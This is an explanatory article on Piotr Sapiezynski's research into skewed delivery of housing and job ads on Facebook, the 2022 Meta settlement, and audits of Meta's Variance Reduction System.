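# Piotr Sapiezynski on ad platform accountability and Meta's Variance Reduction System

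## Why does Sapiezynski hold the platform responsible, and not only the advertiser?

Piotr Sapiezynski is a computer scientist at Northeastern University in Boston who studies how Facebook decides which users see which ads. His staff page, *Piotr Sapiezynski*, lists him as an assistant research professor working on privacy and fairness in machine learning. He has no inside access to Facebook. He and his colleagues buy ads like any other customer, then study the figures Facebook gives every advertiser about the people who saw them.

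Much of this work concerns ads for housing, jobs and credit, called opportunity ads here, where US law forbids discrimination. The public argument about discrimination on Facebook began with advertisers, such as a landlord who uses Facebook's menus to keep Black users from seeing an ad for an apartment. Sapiezynski and his co-authors showed that a landlord who excludes nobody can still reach a skewed audience, because Facebook chooses which of the targeted users see the ad. In a 2022 settlement with the US government, Facebook's parent company, Meta, agreed to change how it makes that choice, and it built the Variance Reduction System as a result.

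### Targeting, delivery and the auction

In the lecture slides *Individual and Societal Effects of Ad Delivery Algorithms*, Sapiezynski divides online advertising into two phases. In ad targeting, the advertiser picks who is eligible to see an ad by place, interests or an uploaded list of names. In ad delivery, the platform picks who actually sees it. An advertiser who targets every adult in Boston can rarely afford to reach them all, so "the platform decides who among the targeted audience will actually see the ad", as Sapiezynski put it in Northeastern University's *Facebook ad algorithms may be harmful to well-informed democratic society* (2022).

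Facebook makes this choice by auction. Whenever it has a free ad slot to show a user, it compares all the ads whose target audience includes that user and shows the one with the highest "total value". Kaplan, Gerzon and colleagues (2022), in *Measurement and Analysis of Implied Identity in Ad Delivery Optimization*, a paper that Sapiezynski co-wrote, give the formula:

total value = (advertiser bid × estimated action rate) + ad quality score

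The bid is a price for the result the advertiser wants, such as a click. Most advertisers only set a budget, and Facebook bids on their behalf. The estimated action rate is Facebook's machine-learning prediction of how likely a particular user is to produce that result. The quality score reflects whether the ad is a scam, clickbait or poorly made.

Suppose an employer bids $2 per click and ad quality plays no role. The ad is worth 6 cents for a user whom Facebook rates 3% likely to click, and 2 cents for a user rated 1% likely. Against a rival ad worth 4 cents for either user, the employer wins only the first user and would have to bid more than $4 to win both. If the users with low ratings are mostly women, the ad goes mostly to men, even though the employer expressed no preference between the users.

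### The 2019 experiments

Before 2019 this was a hypothesis. When the US Department of Housing and Urban Development sued Facebook that year, the company replied that the department had "no evidence" that ad delivery created discrimination. For *Discrimination through Optimization* (2019), Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues, including Miranda Bogen and Aaron Rieke of the technology nonprofit Upturn, looked for such evidence by running hundreds of ads, which cost over $8,500.

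Sapiezynski and his colleagues ran ads in batches, at the same time and with the same budget and target audience, and changed only the content. Every ad in a batch therefore competed with the same advertisers for the same people. That competition may skew the audiences of every ad in a batch, so a single skewed audience is weak evidence that Facebook is responsible. But a difference between the audiences of two ads in the same batch has to come from how Facebook treats their content.

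Facebook tells advertisers the gender, age and location of an ad's audience, but not their race. The researchers therefore inferred race from location, using North Carolina's public voter records, in which voters state their own race. They built a list of white voters from the media markets around Raleigh, Durham and Wilmington and Black voters from those around Charlotte, Greensboro and Greenville, and uploaded it to Facebook as the target audience. If Facebook reported that someone in Raleigh had seen the ad, they counted that person as white. About a tenth of the ads were shown outside these markets, so the researchers could not infer the race of the people who saw them.

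Sapiezynski and his colleagues advertised jobs in eleven occupations, using five different pictures for each and linking the ads to real listings. Facebook showed the ads for lumber work to an audience that was 90% male and 72% white. The audience for supermarket cashier jobs was 85% female, and the audience for taxi jobs was 75% Black. The audience for janitor jobs was over 65% female and over 75% Black.

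The housing ads varied in price and in whether the home was for rent or for sale. They showed little skew by gender, but the estimated white share of the audience ran from 27% for luxury rentals to 49% for cheap houses to buy. The team ran each housing ad twice and swapped the races between the two groups of markets, so that a local preference, such as one for luxury rentals in Charlotte, would not be mistaken for a racial difference. They did not do this for the job ads, so the racial figures for those ads are somewhat weaker than the housing ones, though the gender figures are unaffected. Three years later, Kaplan and colleagues advertised the same eleven occupations to lists from Florida and North Carolina, swapping the races between the states, and again found clear differences by occupation.

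Two experiments by Ali and colleagues suggest that Facebook's software classifies an ad's picture and predicts from it who will be interested, rather than starting with an even audience and following the clicks. In one, they made the pictures 98% transparent, so that people saw a blank white square while the image data remained in the file. When they targeted all US users, the audience was about 60% men for the invisible "masculine" pictures and about 45% for the "feminine" ones, a difference that users' reactions to the pictures could not explain. In the other, they swapped the pictures of a bodybuilding ad and a cosmetics ad after six and a half hours. Within an hour, the gender split of the two audiences had reversed, with no significant change in how often men or women clicked.

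Prediction explains only part of the skew. The economists Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker found that an ad for science careers went mostly to men, although women clicked on it more often, and they suspected that women cost more to reach. Ali and colleagues saw the same pattern when they ran one ad on daily budgets from $1 to $50. Men made up over 55% of the audience on the smallest budgets and under 45% on the largest. An ad with a small budget loses the auctions for people whom many advertisers want. The researchers acknowledge that this part of the skew would remain even if Facebook switched off its predictions. That complicates the case against the platform, since other advertisers' bids cause some of the skew. Still, no single advertiser intends the outcome or can see its cause, and Facebook designs and runs the auction.

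The experiments also bear on Facebook's argument in court that advertisers were "wholly responsible for deciding where, how, and when to publish their ads", which Ali and colleagues call misleading. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act shields US internet platforms from liability for what others publish on them. Ali and colleagues add that courts ask whether a platform has materially contributed to the illegal conduct, a test that no court had yet squarely applied to ad delivery. They describe skew in job and housing ads as potentially discriminatory in a legal sense, but they do not claim that Facebook broke the law, and they say their results concern their own ads and not all ads of the kind.

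The 2022 study by Kaplan and colleagues isolated the effect of the face in an ad's picture. With stock photos, ads that showed Black people reached an audience that was 73.8% Black, against 56.3% for ads that showed white people. To rule out clothing or lighting, the team then generated artificial faces and altered only apparent age, gender or race, and the racial gap persisted. One ad for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 55% Black when it showed a Black man's face and 28% Black when it showed a white man's. Sapiezynski said in Northeastern University's *Facebook’s ad delivery algorithm is discriminating based on race, gender and age* that Facebook might deny that it sorts pictures by race, but "effectively, it is doing race classification on pictures of people".

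### Facebook's first fix

Facebook's first remedy dealt with targeting. Starting in 2016, ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, reported that it could buy housing ads on Facebook that excluded African Americans or Jews. It also found job ads, some from companies such as Uber, that excluded people by age and gender. Civil rights groups and a labor union took legal action. The American Civil Liberties Union's *Facebook Agrees to Sweeping Reforms to Curb Discriminatory Ad Targeting Practices* describes charges the organization filed in 2018 on behalf of the union and several job seekers, who said employers had aimed job ads at younger men.

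Facebook settled civil rights complaints about its ad platform in March 2019. Advertisers of housing, jobs and credit could no longer target by age, gender or ZIP code. According to Multichannel News' *Facebook Settles Civil Rights Complaints, Suits, Related to Ad Platform*, these advertisers also had to certify that they complied with anti-discrimination law, and Facebook agreed to study possible unintended bias in its own algorithms and to meet the plaintiffs every six months for three years.

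The settlement also changed Lookalike Audiences, a tool in which Facebook itself picks the audience. An advertiser uploads a list, perhaps of existing customers, and Facebook finds other users who share "common qualities" with them. For opportunity ads, Facebook replaced this tool with Special Ad Audiences. Advertisers used the new tool in the same way, but its algorithm did not use age, gender, relationship status, religious or political views, school or ZIP code.

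Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*, tested whether the change made a difference. They made lists from voter records with a known skew, such as 10,000 women and no men. They had Facebook build a Lookalike Audience and a Special Ad Audience from each list. For gender and age, they then ran the same bland ad for Google's search page to both audiences and compared who saw it.

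For race and party, the researchers used a different method, based on Facebook's estimate of how many people an ad could reach in a day. In their example, a large list of white voters contained 81,000 reachable people. When they excluded that list from a Lookalike Audience, the audience's estimated reach fell from 397,000 to 360,000. The audience had therefore included 37,000 of the white voters on the list, or about 46% of those reachable. Repeating the calculation with a list of Black voters gives a percentage to compare with this one.

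| Source list | What the researchers measured | Lookalike Audience | Special Ad Audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| All women | Women among those who saw the ad | 96.1% | 91.2% |
| All men | Men among those who saw the ad | over 99% | over 95% |
| Black voters | Share of the large Black list / white list inside the audience | 61.0% / 16.0% | 62.3% / 12.3% |
| White voters | Share of the large white list / Black list inside the audience | 42.0% / 16.9% | 35.8% / 10.4% |
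| Democrats | Share of the large Democratic list / Republican list inside the audience | 51.6% / 31.8% | 42.2% / 25.8% |

The results for age were similar to those for gender. With either tool, a list of 18- to 24-year-olds produced an almost entirely young audience. The results for race are less certain because most members of each audience were on neither voter list, so their race is unknown. The researchers call these results suggestive, not conclusive. When they repeated the test with twenty separate samples of each race, the skew persisted in Special Ad Audiences, though it was slightly smaller than in Lookalike Audiences.

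They then posed as Facebook, looking to hire more people like its current staff. They generated every address of two to five letters ending in @fb.com, over 12 million in total, and Facebook matched 11,000 to real accounts. When they ran a job ad to the Special Ad Audience built from these accounts, 88% of the people shown it were men, compared with 54% for an audience built from random phone numbers. Men aged 25 to 34 made up 48% of the first group and 15% of the second. An employer who trusted the tool to prevent discrimination would have advertised mainly to young men.

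Ad delivery added its own skew. When the team sent different job ads to the audience built from random phone numbers, 72% of the people reached by the supermarket ad were women, and 66% of those reached by the ad for artificial intelligence jobs were men.

Sapiezynski and his co-authors attributed the result to how large algorithms work, and did not accuse Facebook of breaking the settlement or building the tool badly. Facebook holds many facts about each user that correlate with gender, age or race. An algorithm that never receives a user's gender can still find people who resemble a list of women, and those people will mostly be women. Removing a sensitive input therefore does not guarantee a fairer outcome. The team made this argument against a rule the housing department proposed in August 2019, which would have given companies a defense against discrimination claims if their algorithms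 did not rely on protected characteristics or close substitutes for them.

Limits on targeting can enlarge the platform's role. An advertiser that can no longer narrow an audience by age or gender has to target more broadly, which gives Facebook more people to choose among. The advertiser also loses a way to correct a skew it notices. On their project website, Kaplan and colleagues write of the "futility" of removing sensitive targeting features. In his slides, Sapiezynski makes the milder claim that restricting targeting "does not guarantee safer outcomes", which fits the evidence better. The settlement did stop landlords and employers from openly excluding people by age or gender, and the Special Ad Audience for women was about five percentage points less female than its predecessor. Sapiezynski later examined the question for political ads in a 2024 study.

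Facebook's response to the audit dealt only with the advertiser's part in the process. In Northeastern University's *Facebook’s ad delivery system still discriminates by race, gender, age*, company spokesman Joe Osborne said that Facebook had gone "above and beyond others" in restricting targeting, and that an advertiser determined to discriminate could do so in any medium. That may be true, but it doesn't address advertisers who don't want to discriminate. ProPublica's *Facebook ads can still discriminate against women and older workers* describes one, Dolese Bros. Its drivers are mostly men, but the company told the reporters that it would gladly hire more women. Over 20,000 people saw its job ad, and 87% of them were men. Without a second ad to compare, nobody can say how much of that imbalance came from Facebook's predictions.

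### Prediction and profit

AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin nonprofit, found the same pattern in Europe. For *Automated discrimination*, the nonprofit's reporters advertised six kinds of job in five countries, targeting the ads only by location. In Germany, Facebook showed the ad for truck drivers to 4,864 men and 386 women, and the ad for child care workers, which ran at the same time, to 6,456 women and 258 men. On Google the gaps never exceeded 20 percentage points and followed no consistent pattern, though the two companies' bidding rules differ too much for a direct comparison.

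Sapiezynski told AlgorithmWatch that the gender split of an ad's audience barely changes over the ad's life, which suggests that Facebook sets it at the start, based on how people reacted to similar earlier ads. "The mechanism is inherently conservative," he said. "It predicts that the past will repeat." And because the prediction governs what people see, "it also creates the future". If few women have clicked on ads for truck drivers, Facebook shows the next such ad to few women, so few can apply or change the prediction by clicking. The experiments support the claim that Facebook makes an early prediction from the ad's content, but they did not follow anyone for long enough to measure the effect on who later applies or gets hired.

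Sapiezynski assumes that a company does whatever earns the most, and he does not attribute the skew in job ads to prejudice at Facebook. As he told Northeastern University, "optimizing for profit does not align with the goals of a healthy society". Users who see dull ads may leave, and Facebook then earns nothing from them. So it avoids showing people ads it expects to bore them, or charges the advertiser more to make up for the income it may lose. On this account, the skew is a by-product of a system that works well commercially, so the company has little reason of its own to remove it.

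Facebook defends its ad delivery with statements such as "We try to show people the ads that are most pertinent to them", which Ali and colleagues quote. This is a good answer for most advertising, and they nearly concede this. When they advertised lists of the year's best albums, Facebook showed the country music ad to an audience that was 80% white and the hip-hop ad to one that was 13% white. They say one could take this as relevance working as intended. Sapiezynski himself is "willing to believe" that the system works well for products.

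His objection concerns what he calls life opportunities, where a good guess about a group can keep an individual from getting a job or a home. A woman who would have liked the lumber job does not see the ad and cannot know that it existed. A newspaper reader can pick up a paper meant for somebody else, but Facebook's users cannot do the same with ads shown to other people. The employer may have wanted her to apply, but does not learn that Facebook didn't show her the ad.

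An employer that wants to diversify its staff can also benefit from the skew. The law and Facebook's own rules prevent it from targeting Black applicants directly, but Kaplan and colleagues note that it can reach more Black users by picturing a Black worker in the ad. In the researchers' job ads, a Black face raised the Black share of the audience by about ten percentage points on average, although the type of job still mattered a great deal. The gender of the person pictured had no significant effect on the gender of the audience for job ads, so an employer cannot count on reaching more women by picturing a woman. An employer who illustrates every vacancy with a white man will also reach fewer Black users, even if no one at the company has considered the effect.

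## What did the 2022 settlement require, and how does the Variance Reduction System work?

The government's case against Facebook began before Sapiezynski and his colleagues published their experiments. In August 2018 the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) filed a complaint about Facebook's housing ads. In March 2019, after an investigation, it formally charged the company with discrimination, and Facebook chose to have a federal court decide the matter. The law then gave the government 30 days to sue. According to the US Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), the two sides suspended this deadline to negotiate, and the talks lasted about three years.

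The Justice Department filed its lawsuit and the settlement on June 21, 2022, and a federal judge in New York approved the settlement on June 27. The department challenged Meta's ad targeting, including Special Ad Audiences, and its ad delivery. According to the department's *United States Attorney Resolves Groundbreaking Suit Against Meta Platforms, Inc*, the complaint alleged disparate treatment because Meta intentionally classified users by traits such as race and sex and designed algorithms that relied on those traits. It also alleged disparate impact, which covers rules that appear neutral but harm one group more than another.

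Meta denied wrongdoing, and the agreement contains no finding against it. Government lawyers had argued in a separate case in 2018 that Section 230 does not protect Facebook from liability for how it delivers housing ads. Because Meta settled, the court never had to rule on that argument or on whether skewed ad delivery breaks housing law.

### The terms

Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, the most the Fair Housing Act allowed but very little for a company of its size. The other terms were more demanding. Meta had to stop offering Special Ad Audiences for housing ads by the end of 2022 and give the government 30 days to object before adding any new targeting option for those ads. It also had to build a system that would bring the actual audience of a housing ad closer to the eligible audience in sex and estimated race.

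Nobody knew in June 2022 how well such a system would work, so the agreement gave the two sides until December to settle on how much it had to achieve. If they failed, the agreement would lapse and the government could go back to court. They reached a deal in January 2023, after a short extension. Meta then launched the Variance Reduction System (VRS) for US housing ads, and the court's oversight ran until June 27, 2026. In return, the government dropped its existing housing claims over these practices and promised not to sue over them while the agreement lasted.

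### How the system measures a skew

The VRS compares two sets of percentages. The first describes the eligible audience, meaning everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and saw at least one ad of any kind on Meta in the last 30 days. The system weights these people by how many ads they saw. Suppose 100 men and 100 women are eligible, and in the last 30 days each man saw 300 ads and each woman saw 600. Women received 60,000 of the 90,000 impressions, so their "eligible ratio" is 67%, although they are half of the people. Meta uses past activity because it cannot know in advance who will log on while an ad is running.

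The second set describes the ad itself. A group's "delivery ratio" is its share of the ad's impressions. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula that combines the two:

variance = ½ Σ |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|

The Σ means the differences for all the groups are added together. This sum counts each misplaced impression twice, once as one group's excess and once as another's shortfall, so the formula halves it. (This "variance" is unrelated to variance in statistics.) If the eligible ratio is 50% men and 50% women, and the ad's impressions go 40% to men and 60% to women, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1, or 10%. To match the eligible audience, a tenth of the ad's impressions would have to move from women to men.

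For race, the formula uses four groups. The eligible ratios in this example are rounded from simulated data in *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023), a report by Guidehouse, the settlement's outside reviewer. The delivery ratios are invented.

| Group | Eligible ratio | Delivery ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 57% | 65% | 8 points |
| Hispanic | 18% | 15% | 3 points |
| Black | 10% | 6% | 4 points |
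| All others | 15% | 14% | 1 point |

The differences add up to 16 points, so the variance is 8%. This would pass the looser of the settlement's two thresholds, 10%, even though Black users received 40% fewer impressions than their eligible ratio implies. A small group can lose much of its share without raising the variance much.

### How the system changes who sees the ad

Meta's *Toward fairness in personalized ads* (2023) describes what happens next. Its first listed author, Miranda Bogen, had worked on the 2019 experiments with Sapiezynski while at Upturn. The paper cites those experiments among the research that raised concerns about ad delivery.

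When a new ad starts running, the VRS only counts impressions. After a fixed number, it calculates the variance and chooses a strategy for the next batch of impressions, then repeats both steps after each batch until the campaign ends. In Meta's example of 15-impression batches, the system can adjust 1,000 times for an ad with 15,000 impressions but only ten times for one with 150. Meta therefore expected the VRS to work less well on ads with few impressions.

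The VRS works by multiplying the advertiser's bid. In the earlier example, the employer's ad was worth 2 cents for a user with a low rating and lost to a rival worth 4 cents. A multiplier of 2.5 raises its value to 5 cents, and it wins. If the ad has reached too few women, the VRS applies a boost when it predicts that showing the ad to this user will reduce the variance. When it predicts an increase, it withholds the boost, and the ad will probably lose. Meta's paper describes only boosts, whereas Imana and colleagues describe adjustments both up and down.

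The VRS is not given the user's gender or race when it makes this choice. It receives a numerical summary of the ads and other content the user has interacted with, along with the latest measurements for the ad. Meta had trained the system in a simulation, where it applied boosts at random and learned which ones reduced variance for which kinds of user. Meta acknowledges that the summaries probably correlate with gender and race. Correlations like these had preserved a skew in Special Ad Audiences, but the VRS uses them to reduce skew.

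Showing an ad to a particular user may narrow the gender gap but widen the racial one. Meta says the VRS must balance these effects and cannot always remove both gaps.

The VRS is also meant to reduce variance whatever its cause, because Meta finds it hard to separate the effect of its own predictions from competition between advertisers, surges in traffic and chance. The remedy is therefore broader than a correction to the predictions, and in principle it can offset skew caused by small budgets.

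### Estimating race

Meta relies on what users enter in their profiles for gender. It keeps no record of their race, so it estimates race with a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which other industries and regulators also use. The method starts with census figures on how people with a given surname describe their race, then adjusts those figures for where the person lives.

Suppose 60% of people with a certain surname are white and 40% are Black. One of them lives in a ZIP code that is home to 0.03% of the country's Black population and 0.01% of its white population. Multiplying the surname and ZIP code percentages for each group gives 40 × 0.03 = 1.2 for Black and 60 × 0.01 = 0.6 for white, so the estimated probability that this person is Black is 1.2 out of 1.8, or 67%. Meta uses a cutoff of 50% when it turns such probabilities into counts. In simulated data, Guidehouse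 found that a different cutoff would change the measured variance.

Meta then adds random noise to the counts, a technique called differential privacy. Without the noise, someone could work out how Meta had classified a user by comparing two counts that differ only by that user. The noise obscures differences that small, and it also hides individual users' traits from the VRS.

Meta presents both choices as a compromise between fairness and privacy. It could not measure a racial skew without estimating race, but outside privacy and civil rights experts had advised it not to collect, hold or infer the race of identifiable people. The compromise makes the system less precise. Noise distorts small counts more than large ones, so Meta cannot make the batches too small, and larger batches give the VRS fewer chances to correct an ad. For the same reason, Meta reduced the method's six racial groups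 to four by combining Asian, Native American and multiracial users. If an ad reached too few Asian users and too many multiracial ones, the two errors could cancel out in the measured variance.

### Why match the eligible audience?

Meta had already tried removing sensitive information from its algorithms. In its paper, Meta says it also looks for and removes such inputs from the models that deliver opportunity ads in the US and Canada. But it accepts that this may not be enough, because people's behavior can reflect past injustice even when an algorithm works as designed. With the VRS, Meta began to measure and correct the outcome.

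Any such correction needs a standard for what the audience should look like. Meta and the government agreed to use the eligible audience, partly because targeting for these ads was already limited. Meta itself raises the objection that this standard ignores what people want. If one group is much less interested in a certain kind of job, showing the ad equally to everyone may push out ads for jobs that members of that group would prefer.

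This is the main conflict between the VRS and delivering ads by relevance. Meta's paper also answers the objection with the example of women who show less interest in physics careers because they have had fewer role models. A system that follows their current interest would help keep it low. Sapiezynski's concern about individuals who differ from their group also applies. Neither point proves that the eligible audience is the ideal standard, but both are reasons not to treat clicks as a neutral measure of what people want.

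### The targets

The two sides agreed on targets for coverage, the share of housing ads whose variance must stay at or below a threshold, so the settlement did not require every ad to match its eligible audience. *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc. f/k/a Facebook, Inc* (2023), a letter from the U.S. Department of Justice to the judge, sets out the targets, which rose in three stages during 2023. The table shows the first and last.

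| Maximum variance | Ads with more than 1,000 impressions: April → December 2023 | Ads with at least 300 impressions: April → December 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Gender, 10% | 82.6% → 91.7% | 80.6% → 90.2% |
| Gender, 5% | 73.2% → 84.5% | 68.5% → 78.3% |
| Estimated race, 10% | 72.2% → 81.0% | 69.7% → 80.1% |
| Estimated race, 5% | 54.3% → 61.0% | 48.5% → 56.8% |

By the end of 2023, 81.0% of the larger housing ads had to have a racial variance of 10% or less. The targets did not limit the variance of the other 19%. The letter gives no figures for ads without the VRS, so the targets alone do not show how much Meta had to improve. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) confirmed, using data Meta supplied, that the company beat all eight final targets between May and August 2024. Among the larger ads, 95.1% met the 10% threshold for gender and 85.5% met it for race.

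Accounts differ on whether the VRS also covers age. The main text of Meta's paper repeatedly lists age alongside gender and race, and Meta planned to group users as under or over 40. But according to a note in the paper, the first version would handle only gender and estimated race. The settlement requires only those two, and age is not a protected trait under the Fair Housing Act. *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, a guide for Upturn (Ebadolahi, June 2025), still described the system as covering only race and gender.

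### Beyond housing, and after June 2026

The settlement applies only to housing ads, but Meta promised from the start to use the system for job and credit ads too. Roy Austin (2023), then Meta's vice president of civil rights, announced in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts*, a post updated in October 2023, that the VRS now covered US job and credit ads. He added that it would reach housing and job ads in Canada by the end of that month. Meta reports in its paper that it could estimate race only in the US, so the Canadian version presumably corrects only for gender.

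Much of the strongest evidence from Sapiezynski and his colleagues concerns job ads. The VRS has always been voluntary for job ads, and the settlement's targets and outside review do not apply to them.

The court's oversight was due to end on June 27, 2026. Neither Meta nor the Justice Department appears to have announced whether it ended on schedule, or whether Meta still runs the VRS. The settlement does not require Meta to keep the system after the agreement's term ends.

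Meta has kept its limits on ad targeting. Under Meta's *Special Ad Categories*, updated in May 2026, advertisers of housing, jobs and financial products still cannot choose users by gender or ZIP code or use Lookalike Audiences, and in the US they cannot choose users by age. A month after the oversight was due to end, Farah and Jain (2026) announced in *Introducing Graph API v26.0 and Marketing API v26.0* that Meta's automated audience tool, Advantage+ Audience, would be on by default when developers set up these ads, unless the advertiser narrowed the audience. Neither document mentions the VRS, but this is only weak evidence that Meta has dropped it, because both documents deal with ad targeting.

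Federal policy has turned against disparate-impact claims. In April 2025 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which told agencies to give such claims low priority and to review existing court orders that rest on them. It is unclear whether that review touched the Meta agreement. Oregon Realtors' *Fair Housing Compliance After the Guidance Reset* (2026) links two further orders from 2025 to the loss of federal guidance the trade group had relied on, including a 1995 memo on housing ads.

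The shift matters for ad delivery because disparate treatment is harder to argue once a company has removed race and gender from its algorithms, which makes disparate impact the more natural claim. But an executive order cannot change the Fair Housing Act, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that the act allows disparate-impact claims. Private groups such as the National Fair Housing Alliance, which sued Facebook in 2018, can bring these claims without the Justice Department.

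## Does the system widen access to housing and jobs, and can outsiders check?

Meta's compliance figures measure how closely the audiences of housing ads match the settlement's standard, but not whether more people hear about homes and jobs as a result. Sapiezynski used a simulation to study that question in *Fairness in Online Ad Delivery* (2024), written with Joachim Baumann, Christoph Heitz and Anikó Hannák. The paper is also part of Baumann's doctoral thesis at the University of Zurich, *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025).

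This paper discusses the VRS only briefly, but it is the one known text under Sapiezynski's name that does so, and no interview in which he comments on the system has been found. Sapiezynski and his co-authors read the settlement as requiring "statistical parity", which means that an ad reaches the same share of every group in its target audience. They note that the VRS adjusts bids without using gender or race, but that if it succeeds, the outcome is the same as if it had used them. They also write that Meta does not give outside auditors enough information to confirm that it has achieved parity.

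### A simulated ad platform

Outside researchers cannot test new fairness rules on Facebook or learn whether a person who never saw an ad would have clicked on it, but they can do both in a simulation. Sapiezynski and his co-authors modeled a platform that decides, user by user, whether to show a single job or housing ad. If the advertiser pays 20 cents per click, showing the ad to a user with a 30% chance of clicking is worth 6 cents to the platform. The platform shows the ad only if it would earn less than 6 cents by showing that user something else.

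The team simulated 1,000 men and 1,000 women, gave each person a chance of clicking (4.8% on average in the basic version), and ran each version 30 times. When the groups did not differ, the ad reached both equally and a fairness rule added no cost. The team then made women more expensive to reach, as happens when other advertisers compete for them.

The table applies the paper's formulas to three prices. Men and women are equally interested in the ad, and the platform earns 3 cents by showing a man something else. The figures are the expected numbers of men and women, out of 1,000 each, who see the ad.

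| Earnings from showing a woman something else | No rule | Equal shares required | Equal shares and an unchanged total required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 cents | 90 men, 90 women | 90 men, 90 women | 90 men, 90 women |
| 14 cents | 90 men, 18 women | 42 men, 42 women | 54 men, 54 women |
| 40 cents | 90 men, 0 women | 0 men, 0 women | 45 men, 45 women |

When a woman's ad slot is worth 14 cents, the rule more than doubles the number of women who see the ad, though the number of men falls by more than half. At 40 cents, the platform's most profitable way to treat the groups equally is to show the ad to no one. Showing it to one man and one woman earns the platform at most 40 cents, even if both are certain to click, and it gives up 43 cents to do so. In the simulation, the platform stopped showing the ad once a woman's slot was worth about 35 cents. This is called leveling down, which means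 narrowing a gap by giving the better-served group less without giving the other group more.

The last column shows the remedy the team tested, which bars the platform from reducing the total number of times it shows the ad. The platform bears the cost of this rule because it must show the ad to some women at a loss. Men still see the ad less than before, but women now see it more. Sapiezynski and his co-authors warn that a real platform could recover its loss by charging advertisers more, unless regulators prevent it.

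The cost also depends on the definition of fairness. In another version, where women's average chance of clicking was 0.5% and men's was 4.8%, statistical parity cost the platform 4% of its earnings from the ad slots in question. Requiring equal click rates among the men and women who saw the ad reduced those earnings by about 0.01%. Requiring the ad to reach equal shares of the men and women who would click on it also cost almost nothing.

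Unlike the settlement's standard, these cheaper standards accept the groups' existing interests. The paper does not say which is right. But in remarks about skewed ad delivery published by Gizmodo, Sapiezynski said efficiency was not a sufficient defense. Newspapers once separated job listings by race and gender, he said, and that may have been effective, but "we decided that this is not the right way to approach this".

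The simulation leaves out the details of the auction and gives every woman's ad slot the same price. According to the paper, fairness might cost less in practice. The simulation also requires exact equality, while the settlement tolerates a variance of up to 10% on most housing ads and more on the rest. The results therefore identify a risk in rules like the settlement's, but testing whether the VRS has the same effect requires real ads.

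### Gaps in the settlement

Basileal Imana, Zeyu Shen, John Heidemann and Aleksandra Korolova ran such ads for their 2025 evaluation. Sapiezynski was not involved, but Korolova had worked with him on the 2019 experiments, and the evaluation cites his simulation as the closest earlier study. Before testing the VRS, Imana and colleagues examined the settlement and argued that Meta could comply with it without giving more people access to opportunities.

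Their main objection is that the settlement counts impressions instead of people. Suppose Meta shows an apartment ad once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman. Men and women each receive half of the impressions, so if the eligible ratio is also half and half, the variance is zero, even though the ad reached 100 men and only one woman. The researchers recommend measuring reach, the number of different people who see the ad.

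The settlement also permits leveling down, because it does not stop Meta from reducing an ad's total impressions. Meta could satisfy it by showing an ad less often to the group that was seeing it more.

The third objection concerns the coverage targets, which give an ad with 1,000 impressions the same weight as one with a million. Meta could in theory correct small ads and leave the largest alone. To gauge the possible effect, Imana and colleagues used public data on 32,867 political ads from 2024, with 1.3 billion impressions in total. The settlement lets 19% of the larger housing ads exceed a racial variance of 10%. In the political sample, the biggest 19% of ads accounted for 79% of all impressions, whereas a random 19% would account for about 19%.

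The researchers present this as a loophole and do not claim that Meta uses it. Guidehouse reported in October 2024 that 83.8% of housing ads with at least 300 impressions met the 10% threshold for race, compared with 85.5% of those with more than 1,000. This gives some reason to doubt that Meta uses the loophole, but neither figure isolates the largest campaigns, where it would matter most. Imana and colleagues suggest separate targets for ads of different sizes.

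### Tests with real ads

An advertiser turns on the VRS by labeling an ad as housing. Imana and colleagues could not leave the label off a genuine housing ad without breaking Meta's rules, so they ran ads for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product, each both with and without the label.

Each ad had a $20 budget, ran for 24 hours and averaged about 1,500 impressions. The audiences came from lists of 30,000 North Carolina voters with equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women. As in the 2019 experiments, the researchers inferred race from location. They tested race and gender separately and repeated every test on three audiences, for a total of 36 pairs of ads.

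The VRS reduced variance. In the race tests, all 18 ads had a variance above 10% without it, but all were below 10% with it, and 15 were below 5%. Variance by gender left less to correct, since 15 of the 18 ads were already below 5% without the VRS.

The results for jobs and credit were much weaker. Meta says it applies the VRS to these ads too, so the researchers ran the hair product ad again under each of those labels. Black users received 60–65% of the impressions without a label and 43–44% with the housing label, close to the estimated eligible ratio of 42%. With the job or credit label, they received 55–60%, and the variance stayed above 10%. The test used a single ad, which was not for a job, but it suggests that Meta's voluntary version reduces variance far less than the one the settlement requires.

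The VRS also made ads more expensive. On average, the versions with the VRS reached 9.8% fewer people for the same money, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12%.

Imana and colleagues looked for leveling down in the six pairs for the hair product ad, which they expected to go mainly to Black women. In four of the six, the VRS reduced the number of people reached in both of the groups they compared. The cause may differ from that in Sapiezynski's simulation, where the platform holds back an ad because it earns more from other ads. Here, higher bids for expensive users may have used up the budget sooner. The researchers could not tell, because Meta does not disclose individual bids to advertisers.

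The researchers also could not see the eligible ratio that Meta used. They estimated it by averaging the results of all the ads with the VRS, which assumes the system works. A separate check supports the estimate. The voters whom Meta matched to real accounts were about 43% Black and 55% female, and the estimated ratios were 42% and 55%.

Other weaknesses are harder to resolve. The two ads in each pair went to different people so that they would not compete with each other, but they may therefore have faced different rival ads. To save money, the researchers did not swap the races between regions, unlike the 2019 team, which did so for its housing ads. All the campaigns were small, lasted one day and used voters from one state. The drop in racial variance was large and consistent enough to be credible despite these weaknesses, but the average changes in reach and cost are a less certain guide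 to large housing campaigns.

Imana and colleagues tried a simpler method to find out whether the extra cost was unavoidable. They split a $20 budget into four $5 campaigns, one each for Black men, Black women, white men and white women, and compared them with a single $20 campaign that used the VRS. In the great majority of 36 comparisons, the split campaigns reached more people in each group at a lower cost per person. The researchers conclude that the extra cost comes from Meta's design, not the settlement's goals.

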